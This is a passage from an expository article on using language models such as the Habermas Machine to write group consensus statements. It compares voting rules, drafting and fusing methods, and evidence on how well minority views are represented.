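D has the highest mean and the highest minimum. It beats A by 5 to 4, B by 6 to 3 and C by 7 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner and the Schulze method elects it. Borda count elects it too, with 18 points to C's 13, A's 12 and B's 11.

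But D is everyone's second choice and nobody's first. Plurality still elects A with four votes. Instant runoff eliminates D immediately and elects B, as it did before D was added. Instant runoff and the Schulze method both cope well with near-copies, but only the Schulze method elects D, the compromise. A system that writes compromises needs a voting rule that takes account of second choices from the start.

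D beats A by a single vote. If the reward model wrongly predicted that one of those five people preferred A, A would win that contest. This is a good reason to let people vote on the last few statements themselves, as the Habermas Machine does.

Winning also doesn't make D a wise policy. It wouldn't be legal in New York, because it lacks the notice required there at the start of each session, and its second reminder would reach some of the isolated users whom critics of mandatory reminders worry about. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. They would use it only within a larger process that selects participants carefully, and they note that citizens' assemblies also hear from experts.

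### Fine-tuned or prompted models

A builder can skip the training and prompt a general-purpose model to write the drafts and predict the ballots, but the evidence from 2024 favored training. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model than Chinchilla, each person's opinion and had it rank the statements. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the reward model's training on human preferences for this task. They also report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to participants' endorsement of the statements, so a builder with a limited budget should probably spend it on predicting ballots before improving the prose.

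Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, and current models may well predict better. A builder can test this with fairly little effort by asking some participants to rank a few statements and counting how many pairs each model puts in the same order as the participants did.

Developers used both approaches in 2025 and 2026. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) ran a prompted version of the Habermas Machine from DeepMind's public code on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Its hosted agents use a prompted Gemini 3 Flash to write opinions and candidate statements and to rank the candidates.

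*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a reinforcement-learning method called GSPO to fine-tune a model that writes one consensus view. The prompt tells the model to count the opinions in each category, determine the direction of the consensus and then write a text that uses arguments from all the valid opinions. The model must also follow the majority's decision, so it can compromise only in the reasons it gives for that decision. This could work well for a yes-or-no question, but it fits the reminder policy less well because D was not a position anyone had taken.

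### How many drafts, and how different

The number of drafts varies widely. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues gave 32 drafts as an example, while Blair and Larson used four, the default in the public code's example. Extra drafts help only if they differ in substance, and the kind of difference seems to matter.

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations on their platform. Two AI judges read each agent's profile and opinion, then decided whether a statement represented that agent better than a baseline statement from a single model call. In one method, a model wrote fifteen drafts, each meant to appeal to a different coalition, and the agents ranked them. The winning drafts beat the baseline in only 24 percent of the first judge's clear verdicts and 36 percent of the second's. The platform's own winners, which the agents had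 both written and ranked, beat it in 62 percent of the first judge's clear verdicts and 93 percent of the second's.

A likely explanation for the gap is that each of the fifteen drafts suited one coalition, whereas the platform's prompt tells agents to look for common ground. The voting rule doesn't explain it. The fifteen-draft method used Bradley–Terry scores and the platform uses the Schulze method, but the platform's rankings did nearly as well when the researchers counted them with Bradley–Terry. Varied options worked well in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the aim was to offer people something that matched their own values, but fifteen partisan texts may not include a compromise. When the aim is a shared text, it may be better to ask for drafts that settle the same disagreement in different ways.

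The size of the effect is uncertain. The judges were models rather than users, and they differed widely on how well the platform did. The platform's statements had also built up over weeks rather than in a single round.

Blair and Larson go further and apply the group's preferences while the model is still writing. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A text's score for person i is the sum, over all its words, of

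log P_i(next word | text so far)

where P_i is the probability that person i's model gives to the next word or word fragment. The score is high when the text is close to what that model would have written. At each step, a separate model proposes likely next words, and the program keeps the four partial texts whose lowest score among the group is highest. This is egalitarian welfare, applied word by word. Choosing only the best immediate word can produce hedging, because the safest next word is often an empty one. A variant that looks four words ahead can accept a controversial opening if a suitable qualification follows.

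For the least satisfied person, the four-text search reached an average perplexity of 2.87, against 6.35 for the best of four complete drafts and 9.67 for the prompted Habermas Machine. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so lower is better. But the search directly optimizes perplexity, and not all the other methods do. Blair and Larson also call the correlation between such scores and a set of ratings by 42 people "still somewhat low". The search is good at finding texts that the simulated people like, but these results don't establish whether real people would like them better.

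### How many rounds of revision

The Habermas Machine's experiments used one critique round, and participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time. The procedure allows more rounds, but each takes people's time and may change little. In the session on compulsory voting, the revised statements changed only minor details, and one of the five participants had dropped out by then.

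A language model can also write the critiques, as it did in Blair and Larson's version of the Habermas Machine, where it based each participant's critique on that person's original opinion. This saves time, but participants cannot object to anything they had not foreseen.

Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, prompted Claude 3 Opus to write compromises between two people's opposed views of how safe or welcoming a public place is, and tried several kinds of automatic feedback. Compromises written from a single prompt often favored one side. Having the model grade its own compromises raised the grades but hardly improved the text. The best method used a separately trained model to score how closely the compromise matched each view in emotional content, and fed both scores back over several revisions. This method also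 did best in a study with 50 participants. The researchers then used the compromises to train two smaller models that write without scoring.

The method selects the compromises with the smallest gap between the two scores. A text that ignored both views equally would have a small gap, so anyone copying this approach should also require both scores to be high.

Habermolt has no rounds, so after an agent has interviewed its user and taken notes, it can write an opinion, rank the candidates or add a new one at any time. The platform places each new candidate in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agents reconsider, and recomputes the winner. Users can edit what their agent wrote if they disagree with it, and the platform sends them a weekly email asking them to review something the agent did. Even so, only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion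 had ever revised one. A builder who wants real criticism from participants is probably safer making it a step in the process, as the Habermas Machine does, than leaving it optional.

### From five people to a thousand

Bakker and colleagues worked with groups of four or five partly because their model could read only a handful of opinions at once. Newer models have largely removed that limit. Tessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 could read a thousand opinions, although they tested groups of no more than five.

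When a text has to satisfy a thousand people, a short, bland statement may win the most endorsement. It is also hard to check a text against a thousand opinions, for example to see whether the model has invented one.

In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose merging groups in stages. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine first finds a statement for each table. It then treats each table as a participant, merges the tables in ten clusters of ten, and merges the ten resulting statements into one. This takes 111 runs, each combining only ten texts, and residents can inspect the statements at every level. OpenAI researchers used a similar approach in 2021 to summarize whole books with a model that could process only about 1,500 words at a time. Using it for deliberation is still a proposal, and Tessler and colleagues call for tests in real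 settings.

Those tests should look closely at what happens to minorities. In the worst case, every merge would follow its majority. Six people at a table of ten would decide its statement, six such tables would decide a cluster, and six such clusters would decide the outcome. A faction of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people, seated in the right places, could then outvote the other 784. But 300 people spread evenly over the tables would be outnumbered seven to three at each one, and their view would be gone after the first stage. The Habermas Machine gives minorities some weight in its statements, so the real effect should be milder, but seating would still affect the outcome.

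A designer could reduce this risk by merging the drafts in stages but keeping each resident's vote separate. The reward model would use each of the 1,000 residents' original written opinions to predict how that person ranks the final drafts. For sixteen drafts, that means 16,000 scores, a modest amount of computing for a small model. The seating could still affect which drafts reach the final vote, but it would no longer change how many votes each one gets.

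## Testing whether a written compromise beats the best existing candidate

In the companion-chatbot example, a model wrote candidate D from nine people's opinions and critiques, and D beat every policy already on the list. But the example and its ratings are invented. Experiments with real people have partly answered whether a written compromise beats the best text a group already has.

### Generated statements against other people's opinions

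Bakker and colleagues ran the closest direct test in 2022. In groups of four, each person wrote an opinion on a policy question, and an AI system wrote three statements based on the group's opinions. Everyone then rated their agreement with each statement and with the other three members' anonymous opinions. For each person, the researchers compared the highest-rated statement with the highest-rated opinion. The statement rated higher 65 percent of the time on topics like those in the training data (189 participants) and 59.5 percent of the time on unfamiliar topics (186 participants).

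The statements' lead was larger, at 78 and 76 percent, when the researchers compared each person's average ratings. That comparison is less useful because a group that votes would adopt its best candidate, and an opinion from the other side often lowers the average of the three.

The test's main weakness, as Bakker and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody wrote the opinions as compromises. Someone arguing for a lower speed limit is explaining their own view, not trying to win over people who disagree, whereas the researchers built the system to find wording the whole group would accept. A selection design would normally offer better candidates than these opinions, such as policy C in the invented example, which nobody rates below 4.

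In another respect, the test is hard on compromises, because it compares them with each person's favorite opinion rather than the one the group would adopt. Suppose the nine people in the invented example rated one another's opinions as they rated the policies behind them. Each has at least one ally and would give that ally's opinion a 7. D, which gets only 5s and 6s, would lose all nine comparisons, even though it beats A, B and C in majority votes. Fewer people have a close ally in a group of four, but it is still a good result for a compromise to win 60 to 65 percent of the time against whichever of three opinions a person agrees with most.

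Participants in the 2022 test couldn't choose their own opinion. In the 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues asked participants at the end of each discussion which text best expressed their current view. Participants chose the final group statement 66.6 percent of the time and their own original opinion 33.3 percent of the time. By then they had read several statements and written a critique, so some had probably changed their views since writing that opinion.

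### Generated statements against human compromises

The 2024 experiments also tested the Habermas Machine against stronger competitors. Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator. The mediators were amateurs trained to write group statements, and they could earn a generous bonus for each one their group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent.

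This lead is smaller than the 2022 lead over opinions, which would be expected if part of the earlier lead came from comparison with texts that weren't written to find agreement. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how large that part was.

Length may explain some of the remaining lead. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had revised the mediators' instructions over several pilots to get longer statements. Length affected the rankings, the endorsement ratings and the quality ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The researchers don't report the same result for the rankings behind the 56–44 split, so that split could partly reflect the difference in length.

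A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions also compared the statements. They judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's personal opinion, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the group's opinions. The machine's advantage may therefore come partly from better writing.

The contest was also uneven because each mediator submitted one statement, while the machine could choose among many drafts. A group that collected a compromise from every member and elected the best one might do better than a single mediator, but the experiment didn't test that. The machine, however, took seconds while the mediators took several minutes, and that difference could matter more to an operator than a twelve-point lead. An operator who can get a human draft has good reason to include it as a candidate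 alongside the machine's, since people preferred the human one 44 percent of the time.

### An elected statement against its revision

The Habermas Machine's critique round is a closer test of whether writing a new statement beats electing an existing one. Each group first votes for the best existing candidate, and at the end everyone chooses between that statement and the winning revised statement. Across three sets of participants, totaling 1,692 people in 349 groups, people chose the revised statement 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time.

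People might favor the revision just because they saw it later or had put work into it. To check this, Tessler and colleagues ran another 50 groups (245 people). Everyone wrote critiques as before, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, one that had received the critiques and one that had not. The groups ranked the statements written with the critiques higher, and the difference remained after controlling for length. Participants had put in the same effort before seeing either kind of statement, so effort can't explain the difference.

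This is the best evidence that writing can improve on electing from a fixed list. A ranking can't express an objection such as "I would accept this without the last sentence", and in this experiment such objections led to texts that people liked better. But the elected statement was also machine-written, so the experiment doesn't show whether a generated text would beat a strong candidate from elsewhere, such as a policy drafted by experts.

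### How much comes from writing and how much from electing

Both systems write several drafts and then hold a simulated election, so either step could explain their success. Bakker and colleagues separated the effects of the two steps by building their system up in stages. They started with a prompted model, gave it three worked examples, replaced it with a fine-tuned model that wrote a single draft, and finally had that model write sixteen drafts and elect the one with the highest predicted average agreement.

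| Step added (2022 system) | Effect on agreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning on highly rated statements | 0.40 | 0.055 |
| Simulated election among sixteen drafts | 0.12 | 0.047 |

The effects are coefficients from a logistic regression. Interpreted in the usual way, they mean that fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 1.5 and the election by about 1.13. The election's effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and the worked examples made no detectable difference. The full system also beat every simpler version on the lowest agreement rating within each group, although it chose drafts by the average.

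In the 2024 system, by contrast, the simulated election mattered most. Tessler and colleagues base this conclusion on experiments that removed parts of the system, but their 2026 review gives no figure for the election's effect.

The cause of the change is not established, but the most plausible explanation is a better reward model. The 2024 model learned from rankings, which its election requires, and more accurate predicted ballots should lead to better choices of draft. The switch from average scores to the Schulze method is a less likely explanation, because changing the formula made no reliable difference in 2022. The drafts may also have differed more from one another in 2024, which would have made the choice among them matter more.

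The 2022 figure probably understates what elections contributed. Bakker and colleagues trained their system in two passes. In the second, participants rated statements that had already won simulated elections, and the best became training examples. Because the drafting model learned from earlier winners, some of the benefit of elections appears in the table as a benefit of fine-tuning. But the 2024 system also learned from its own best statements, so this alone can't explain why the two results differ.

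A builder can measure how much the election helps by showing participants the elected draft alongside one picked at random. If participants like the two equally well, choosing by predicted ballots is no better than choosing at random.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the system finds common ground at either step or simply writes sensible text that would appeal to anyone. They silently left some participants' opinions out of the prompt. Those participants gave similar ratings for quality to people whose opinions the model had read, but rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, a difference that the text's general appeal can't explain.

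### Whether people's views moved

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants their positions before and after the discussions. They measured *group agreement* as the share of people on one side of an issue minus the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of participants. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger raises the score by 40 points, so a rise of eight points equals about one such move in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

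Reading other people's opinions had no such effect. In a further 75 groups, 372 people rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their agreement moved half a point in the other direction, a change indistinguishable from zero. This comparison was meant to isolate the exchange of views. It did not include the equivalent test for a selection design, in which a group would vote on its members' opinions and adopt the winner.

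Human mediators may bring people together as well as the machine does. In an exploratory analysis of the discussions where the mediator's statement beat the machine's, views converged to a similar degree. If that holds up, a good group statement helps people converge whether a person or a machine writes it.

Participants reported no change in their position in 60.3 percent of discussions and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1 percent. The initial majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29 to 32 percent of discussions compared with 20 to 26 percent.

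A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to match the UK population, produced a similar rise in agreement. All its groups discussed the same nine questions over three weeks, so the researchers could see whether the groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit did not change.

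People may converge because they heard a good argument or because the less confident members gave way, so convergence isn't always a success. An operator choosing a chatbot's default policy mainly needs one that people can accept, and the nine people in the invented example could all accept D without changing their minds about candor and comfort.

### Picking or fusing on ordinary tasks

Much more evidence comes from everyday uses of language models, where a developer generates several answers to one prompt and then either picks the best or has a model combine them into a new answer. Combining them often gives a better result than picking one.

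*Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) compared picking one of five answers with fusing all five, using open-ended prompts in eleven languages. A reward model picked the answer, and Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, did the fusing. Another model judged the results against answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Command A had also written the five answers, the fused answer did better than the picked one in nine of the eleven languages. When a much smaller model had written them, fusing improved the results by as much as 10.8 percentage points, but some of that gain may have come from having a stronger model write the final answer.

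The same researchers found that fusing candidates can beat even perfect selection. They scored translations from English against reference translations to identify the best of the five candidates for each text. In German, Russian and Chinese, the fused translations scored higher on average than these best candidates.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, made a fairer comparison by using the same model to write three answers and then either pick one or fuse them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-based Synthesizer*, trained a small model to analyze several answers and write a better one, and compared it with a majority vote. In the table, chat scores are the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, and mathematics scores are the percentage of correct answers.

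| Test | One answer | Picked | Fused | Perfect pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: chat, GPT-4o mini | 48.0 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 61.7 |
| Li and colleagues: chat, Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 36.1 |
| Li and colleagues: mathematics, GPT-4o mini | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues: mathematics, average of seven models | 55.2 | 60.8 | 62.6 | not given |

Fusing did better than picking in every row, but sometimes by very little, and it fell well short of a perfect pick wherever that figure is available. Li and colleagues attribute its lead to language models' training, which gives them far more practice at writing answers than at judging them. Fusing may therefore do better partly because the model judges poorly. The same problem could affect tests of consensus statements, since a simulated election with inaccurate ballots could make writing look better than it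 is. People who cast their own votes avoid this problem because they don't have to guess their own preferences.

More recent work is less favorable to fusing, though results are mixed. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that fusing beat the next-best method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with no single right answer. On about 1 percent of questions that do have a right answer, the fused answer was correct even though every original answer was wrong. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that small models trained to pick the best answer can do as well as fusing, and cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that fused answers often copy one of the originals.

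When a model fuses several answers into a correct one, it may have solved the problem again without using them. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) added a control to distinguish a fresh solution from one that draws on the earlier answers. A 4-billion-parameter model received a competition mathematics problem and four earlier answers, and wrote a new one. In the control condition, it saw only the problem. The table shows the percentage of new answers that were correct, by how many of the four earlier answers were right.

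| Correct answers among the four | Majority vote | Fused | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.5 | 27.7 |
| One | 15.6 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
| Two or more | 96.0 | 88.7 | 59.7 |

Fusing four wrong answers sometimes produced a correct one, but probably not by skillfully combining them, because the model did better when it hadn't seen them. When shown the wrong answers, it wrote about a fifth as much, and its errors usually repeated one of them. Fusing clearly helped when at least two answers were right, but a simple vote did at least as well in those cases. The difference between 96.0 and 88.7 percent could be chance, as could the advantage of fusing over a fresh attempt when one answer was right.

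These results come from one small model on sixty problems, and today's leading models are far stronger, but the control is useful for any model. For consensus statements, the control would be to ask the model to write a balanced statement from the question alone, without seeing anyone's opinion, then check whether the group likes it just as well. Bakker and colleagues' test of omitting opinions comes close, but it removed only one or two of the five opinions.

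### Why a more correct answer isn't a fairer one

When several models attempt the same mathematics problem, the correct answer is the same for all of them. A correct step is correct whichever model wrote it, so a fused answer can keep the good steps and drop the mistakes. Agreement is also evidence that an answer is right, because models that make different mistakes are more likely to agree on the right answer than on any particular wrong one.

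Neither point carries over to a conflict between values. In the invented example, six of the nine people prefer C to B. That doesn't make it likely that the other three are mistaken about how much candor matters, and a system that treated their view as an error to remove would be unjust to them. Bakker and colleagues make the same distinction when explaining why they built their system. They consider it reasonable to assume shared preferences when summarizing an article, where the article's facts determine what the summary should contain, but not when people must decide something together.

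Fusing also improves many ordinary answers by making them more complete. If one answer to a health question mentions a side effect and another gives a reason to see a doctor, a fused answer can include both. Differing values often can't be combined this way. For example, a policy can't remind users at the start of every session and also remind them only when they ask. Someone has to give something up, and counting correct or useful points can't determine who should.

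In the chat experiments above, a single model's judgment stood in for everyone's, although open-ended chat has no answer key and so might seem closer to a question of values. In the invented example, a judge whose ratings matched those of the four people who favor A would give A a 7 and the compromise, D, a 6, making D look worse. A judge whose ratings matched those of the three who favor B would give A a 1 and D a 5, making D look much better, and neither judge's ratings would describe the group as a whole.

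The average rating can rise even when some people end up worse off. Suppose an operator replaces C with a new policy that the four rate 7, the three rate 2 and the two rate 7. The average rises from 4.67 to 5.33, while the lowest rating falls from 4 to 2. An evaluation that reports only the average would count this as progress. A test of fairness has to collect ratings from the people whose values conflict and report the results for each side, including those who lost the vote.

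The experiments on ordinary tasks show that a model can combine material from several texts into one that is better than any of them, at least when there is an agreed measure of quality. This makes it more plausible that a model could write a good compromise, but the preference experiments with real groups remain the relevant evidence.

### Newer models, other countries and a direct test

That evidence is narrow because the 2022 and 2024 systems were both built on Chinchilla and all the participants lived in the UK. Tessler and colleagues have no reason to think their results depend on anything specifically British, but acknowledge that they don't know whether the results would hold elsewhere.

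Newer studies mostly address other questions, and none of the three described here repeats the British preference tests. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) used GPT-5 as a mediator. Each of 164 participants in the United States played a seller in a dispute with an AI buyer, with a human mediator, an AI mediator or none. This design can test whether mediation helps two parties settle, but it doesn't involve a group choosing between texts. *Consensus or Diversity?* compared two kinds of AI support in Dutch group discussions of polarizing climate policies, looking at the quality of the discussion, participants' experiences and polarization. Low and colleagues used recent models to compare ways of writing a statement, but had other models judge the results.

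Current models write much better than Chinchilla did, so their lead over human mediators might well be larger in a new test, though it might be smaller if the mediators could use the same models to help them write.

A direct test would run both designs with the same group. Each member would write an opinion and a proposal they thought the others could accept. Under the selection design, the group would rank the proposals and elect one. Under the synthesis design, a model would write statements from the opinions, and the group would elect one. The members would then choose between the two winners without knowing where either came from. The organizers would keep the texts to a similar length and record the lowest rating for each as well as the overall preference.

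If the true split were 56 to 44, as it was against the human mediators, the test would need about 540 independent choices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a split of 65 to 35, it would need about 85. Members of one group all judge the same pair of texts, so their choices aren't fully independent, and the test would need more choices than these figures.

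## Keeping minority positions in the text

The lowest rating in a group shows whether a compromise left someone unhappy, but not which of three things happened to that person's view. *Outvoting* means a candidate expressing the view lost. *Omission* means the adopted text doesn't contain the view. A *token mention* means the text refers to the view but would require the same thing without the reference.

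| Loss | In the invented chatbot example | Design most at risk | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoting | B is on the ballot and loses | Selection | Look at the candidates and the count |
| Omission | The text sets out policy A and nothing else | Synthesis | Compare the text with each person's opinion |
| Token mention | The text grants that some users want regular reminders, then sets out policy A | Synthesis | Delete the mention and see whether the policy changes |

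A selection design can also omit a view if nobody puts it on the ballot. Low and colleagues partly address this in Habermolt, the platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, by letting any agent that has read the opinions add a candidate when it judges that an important position is missing. The new candidate still has to win the vote, so a hybrid of drafting and voting can lose a minority's view at either stage.

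If seven people want one thing and two want the opposite, the seven can fairly outvote the two after a proper hearing. Leaving the minority view out of the text is harder to defend, because readers can't tell that anyone disagreed. A token mention may be worse, since it suggests that the view influenced the text when it didn't.

Omission can also be hard to spot. Bakker and colleagues print a randomly chosen case in which five people discussed whether the government should subsidize house prices. Four were in favor, mostly with conditions, and the fifth was against, arguing that subsidies would weaken the incentive to work hard and save. The system wrote in the group's name that the government should subsidize house prices, then repeated one supporter's paragraph almost word for word. Someone who read only this statement would not know that one of the five objected. The Habermas Machine's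 statements on Britain's ties to Europe and on eating animals, which Blair and Larson reprint, also repeat most of one participant's paragraph. In such cases a synthesis design has in effect selected one person's opinion, and readers can't tell whose unless they read all the opinions.

But including more of what people wrote doesn't always make a text more welcome, so counting the points it includes is no substitute for asking people what they think of it. In another of Bakker and colleagues' examples, four people discussed banning smoking in the home. One wanted a ban and three didn't, though two of those three were worried about children. The full system's text proposed no ban in the home and didn't mention children, and all three opponents of a ban agreed with it. A simpler version of the system proposed a ban only where children are present, and just one of the three agreed. The person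 who wanted a complete ban disagreed with both texts, and more strongly with the partial ban.

### How much weight minorities had in the 2024 statements

Tessler and colleagues measured inclusion in the Habermas Machine's statements with text embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, 768 of them in this case, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The analysis had four steps:

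1. For each question, embed a sentence that agrees with a proposal, such as raising taxes, and one that disagrees, and draw a line between the two.
2. Place every opinion and every group statement along that line, which reduces each text to one number between disagreement and agreement.
3. Find the weights on the members' opinions that best reproduce the positions of the group statements, with the weights adding up to 1.
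4. Add up the weights of the members in the minority, identified by how they had rated the proposal before the discussion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four members' opinions are at 0.8 on the line and the fifth member's is at 0.2. A group statement at 0.62 gives the fifth member a weight of 0.3, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. That is more than the one-fifth each member would get under equal weighting. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each kind of split, such as four to one or three to two, and then averaged them.

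Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their weight in the first statements matched that share, at 0.29. In the statements revised after the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03). Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to critique it, and that the revision then moves toward the minority. Participants also preferred the revised statements, so the extra weight doesn't seem to have reduced support for the statements much. This is a good reason for a builder to keep the critique round.

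There is less evidence that the machine includes minority views better than a person would. Outside raters who compared its statements with those of human mediators thought the machine captured the majority's perspective better, but saw no difference in whether the minority's view was included. That comparison had no critique round, so it did not test the revised statements, which gave the minority more weight.

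A minority can also lose supporters even when the text gives its position full weight. In these experiments, majorities grew more often than minorities. If people had changed sides at random, minorities should have grown more often, because a majority has more members who could leave. This suggests a real pull toward the majority. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved simply because they had read many statements on the majority's side. They found no such relationship and concluded that the content of the statements mattered more than repeated exposure, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of exposure.

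### What an embedding weight cannot show

The weight of 0.36 is an average over hundreds of discussions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that minorities' influence in these experiments is an empirical finding that holds only on average. Some statements may have included large concessions to the minority while others left its views out, so members of a particular group cannot rely on the average.

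The measure also reduces each text to a position on a single line. A person's position on that line correlated at 0.64 with their own rating of the proposal, so it accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the ratings. The reasons people gave affect the measure only if they shift a text along the line. Someone who agrees with the majority for an unusual reason counts as part of the majority, and their reason can be dropped from the consensus text without changing the minority's measured weight.

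Token mentions are a particular problem for this method. A sentence acknowledging that some people want reminders at every session would probably move a statement toward policy B, even if the next sentence adopts A. A text that takes no position might land near the middle and look like a compromise. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call the measure imperfect for a different reason. Common ground often comes from a new idea or a new framing of the question, and a new idea may have no natural place between yes and no. Policy D in the invented example, with a reminder at sign-up and another when a user seems confused, is one such idea.

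An embedding weight is therefore useful for checking a whole system for a consistent tilt, but it doesn't guarantee anything to a particular minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* considers what a coalition of, say, 30 percent of participants should be guaranteed. One answer from social choice theory is the *proportional veto*, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. Roughly, a group with a share s of the voters can block a candidate if all its members prefer the same set of other candidates, and that set contains more than a share 1 − s of all candidates.

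In the invented example, the three people who favor B are a third of the group, so they can block any policy if they prefer more than 67 percent of the list to it. They prefer B, C and D to A, which is 75 percent of the list, so they can block A. If one of the two people who favor C switched to A, A would have five of the nine first-place votes and the Schulze method would elect it, but the three could still block it.

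The protection is weaker for smaller groups. To block a policy, the two people who favor C would both need to prefer more than 78 percent of the list to it, which is impossible with four policies. With sixteen drafts, they could block a draft if they both preferred thirteen others to it. A longer list can therefore give a small minority more protection, provided the drafts really differ.

### Removing an opinion and changing the formula

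When Bakker and colleagues silently left some opinions out of the prompt, the people left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the people included (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). That figure is an average over everyone left out, many of whom probably had allies among the people included. A lone dissenter might lose more by being left out, or might lose nothing because the statement wouldn't have reflected that opinion anyway, and the test doesn't distinguish these cases.

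A builder can run a version of this test without recruiting anyone. The system writes the statement several times with one person's opinion included and several times with it left out. If nobody can tell the two sets apart, the opinion had no effect on the text. If the statements written with the opinion only add a sentence acknowledging it and keep the same policy, the person got a token mention. Testing the opinions of the people furthest from the majority would cover the cases where omission is most likely.

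Changing the formula that picks the winning draft, a seemingly more direct safeguard for minority positions, made no reliable difference in Bakker and colleagues' experiment. Drafts chosen by the mean, the product or the minimum of the predicted ratings should each have done best on their own measure, but none did. Only one comparison differed from chance, and it was the opposite of what the formulas were meant to produce, because drafts chosen by the mean had a higher minimum rating than drafts chosen by the minimum.

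According to the researchers, this is because choosing by the mean already helped the least satisfied person. Their main system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 41 percent of the discussions where the group had started out divided, compared with 32 to 34 percent for simpler versions. In the remaining six in ten or so divided discussions, no statement satisfied everyone, and changing the formula didn't help those groups.

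### Minority views in summaries of public input

Governments and companies often want a summary of what the public thinks, and a summary that omits a minority's proposal is inaccurate. A consensus statement can fairly leave the proposal out because people bargained over the text, but a summary involves no bargaining.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. Each participant also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The models summarized the opinions. A small model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each person on a scale from 0 to 1.

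Across all the models, people who considered themselves a minority got lower scores. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were 0.07 apart on the average of the study's four quality measures. The researchers attribute the larger gap on tariffs to that question having relatively few minority responses.

They also identified minorities without relying on how people saw themselves. They used software to embed every opinion and pick out those unlike others on the same side or the same topic. One person, for example, supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. For most models, these unusual opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size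 doesn't explain the gaps.

The two methods picked out groups of people that overlapped by less than 10 percent. Many who felt alone in their views had written something fairly common, often in an uncertain tone, while people with rare arguments mostly didn't realize how rare they were. A builder who checks for only one kind of minority may therefore miss the other. For example, asking participants whether they feel outnumbered is easy, but it would miss most people with rare arguments.

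The small model's scores correlated only moderately with people's own ratings, at about 0.48, though this was much better than the next-best judge's 0.20 or so. If the model is worse at recognizing when a summary covers an unusual opinion, part of the gap comes from the scoring and not from the summaries. The random split can't rule that out. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But its summaries improved with more opinions only up to about 100, so a model that can take in a thousand won't necessarily use them.

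The same issue arises when US agencies propose a regulation, because they must invite and consider public comments before issuing the final rule. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze the comments. *When Models Disagree* (2026) argues that the usual accuracy scores can make such an analysis look valid without testing whether it faithfully represents the comments. This matters in practice because officials who read only the summary will take it for the full record of comments. The paper's evidence comes from 1,260 comments on a rule about what food stores must stock to take part in SNAP, the federal food-aid program.

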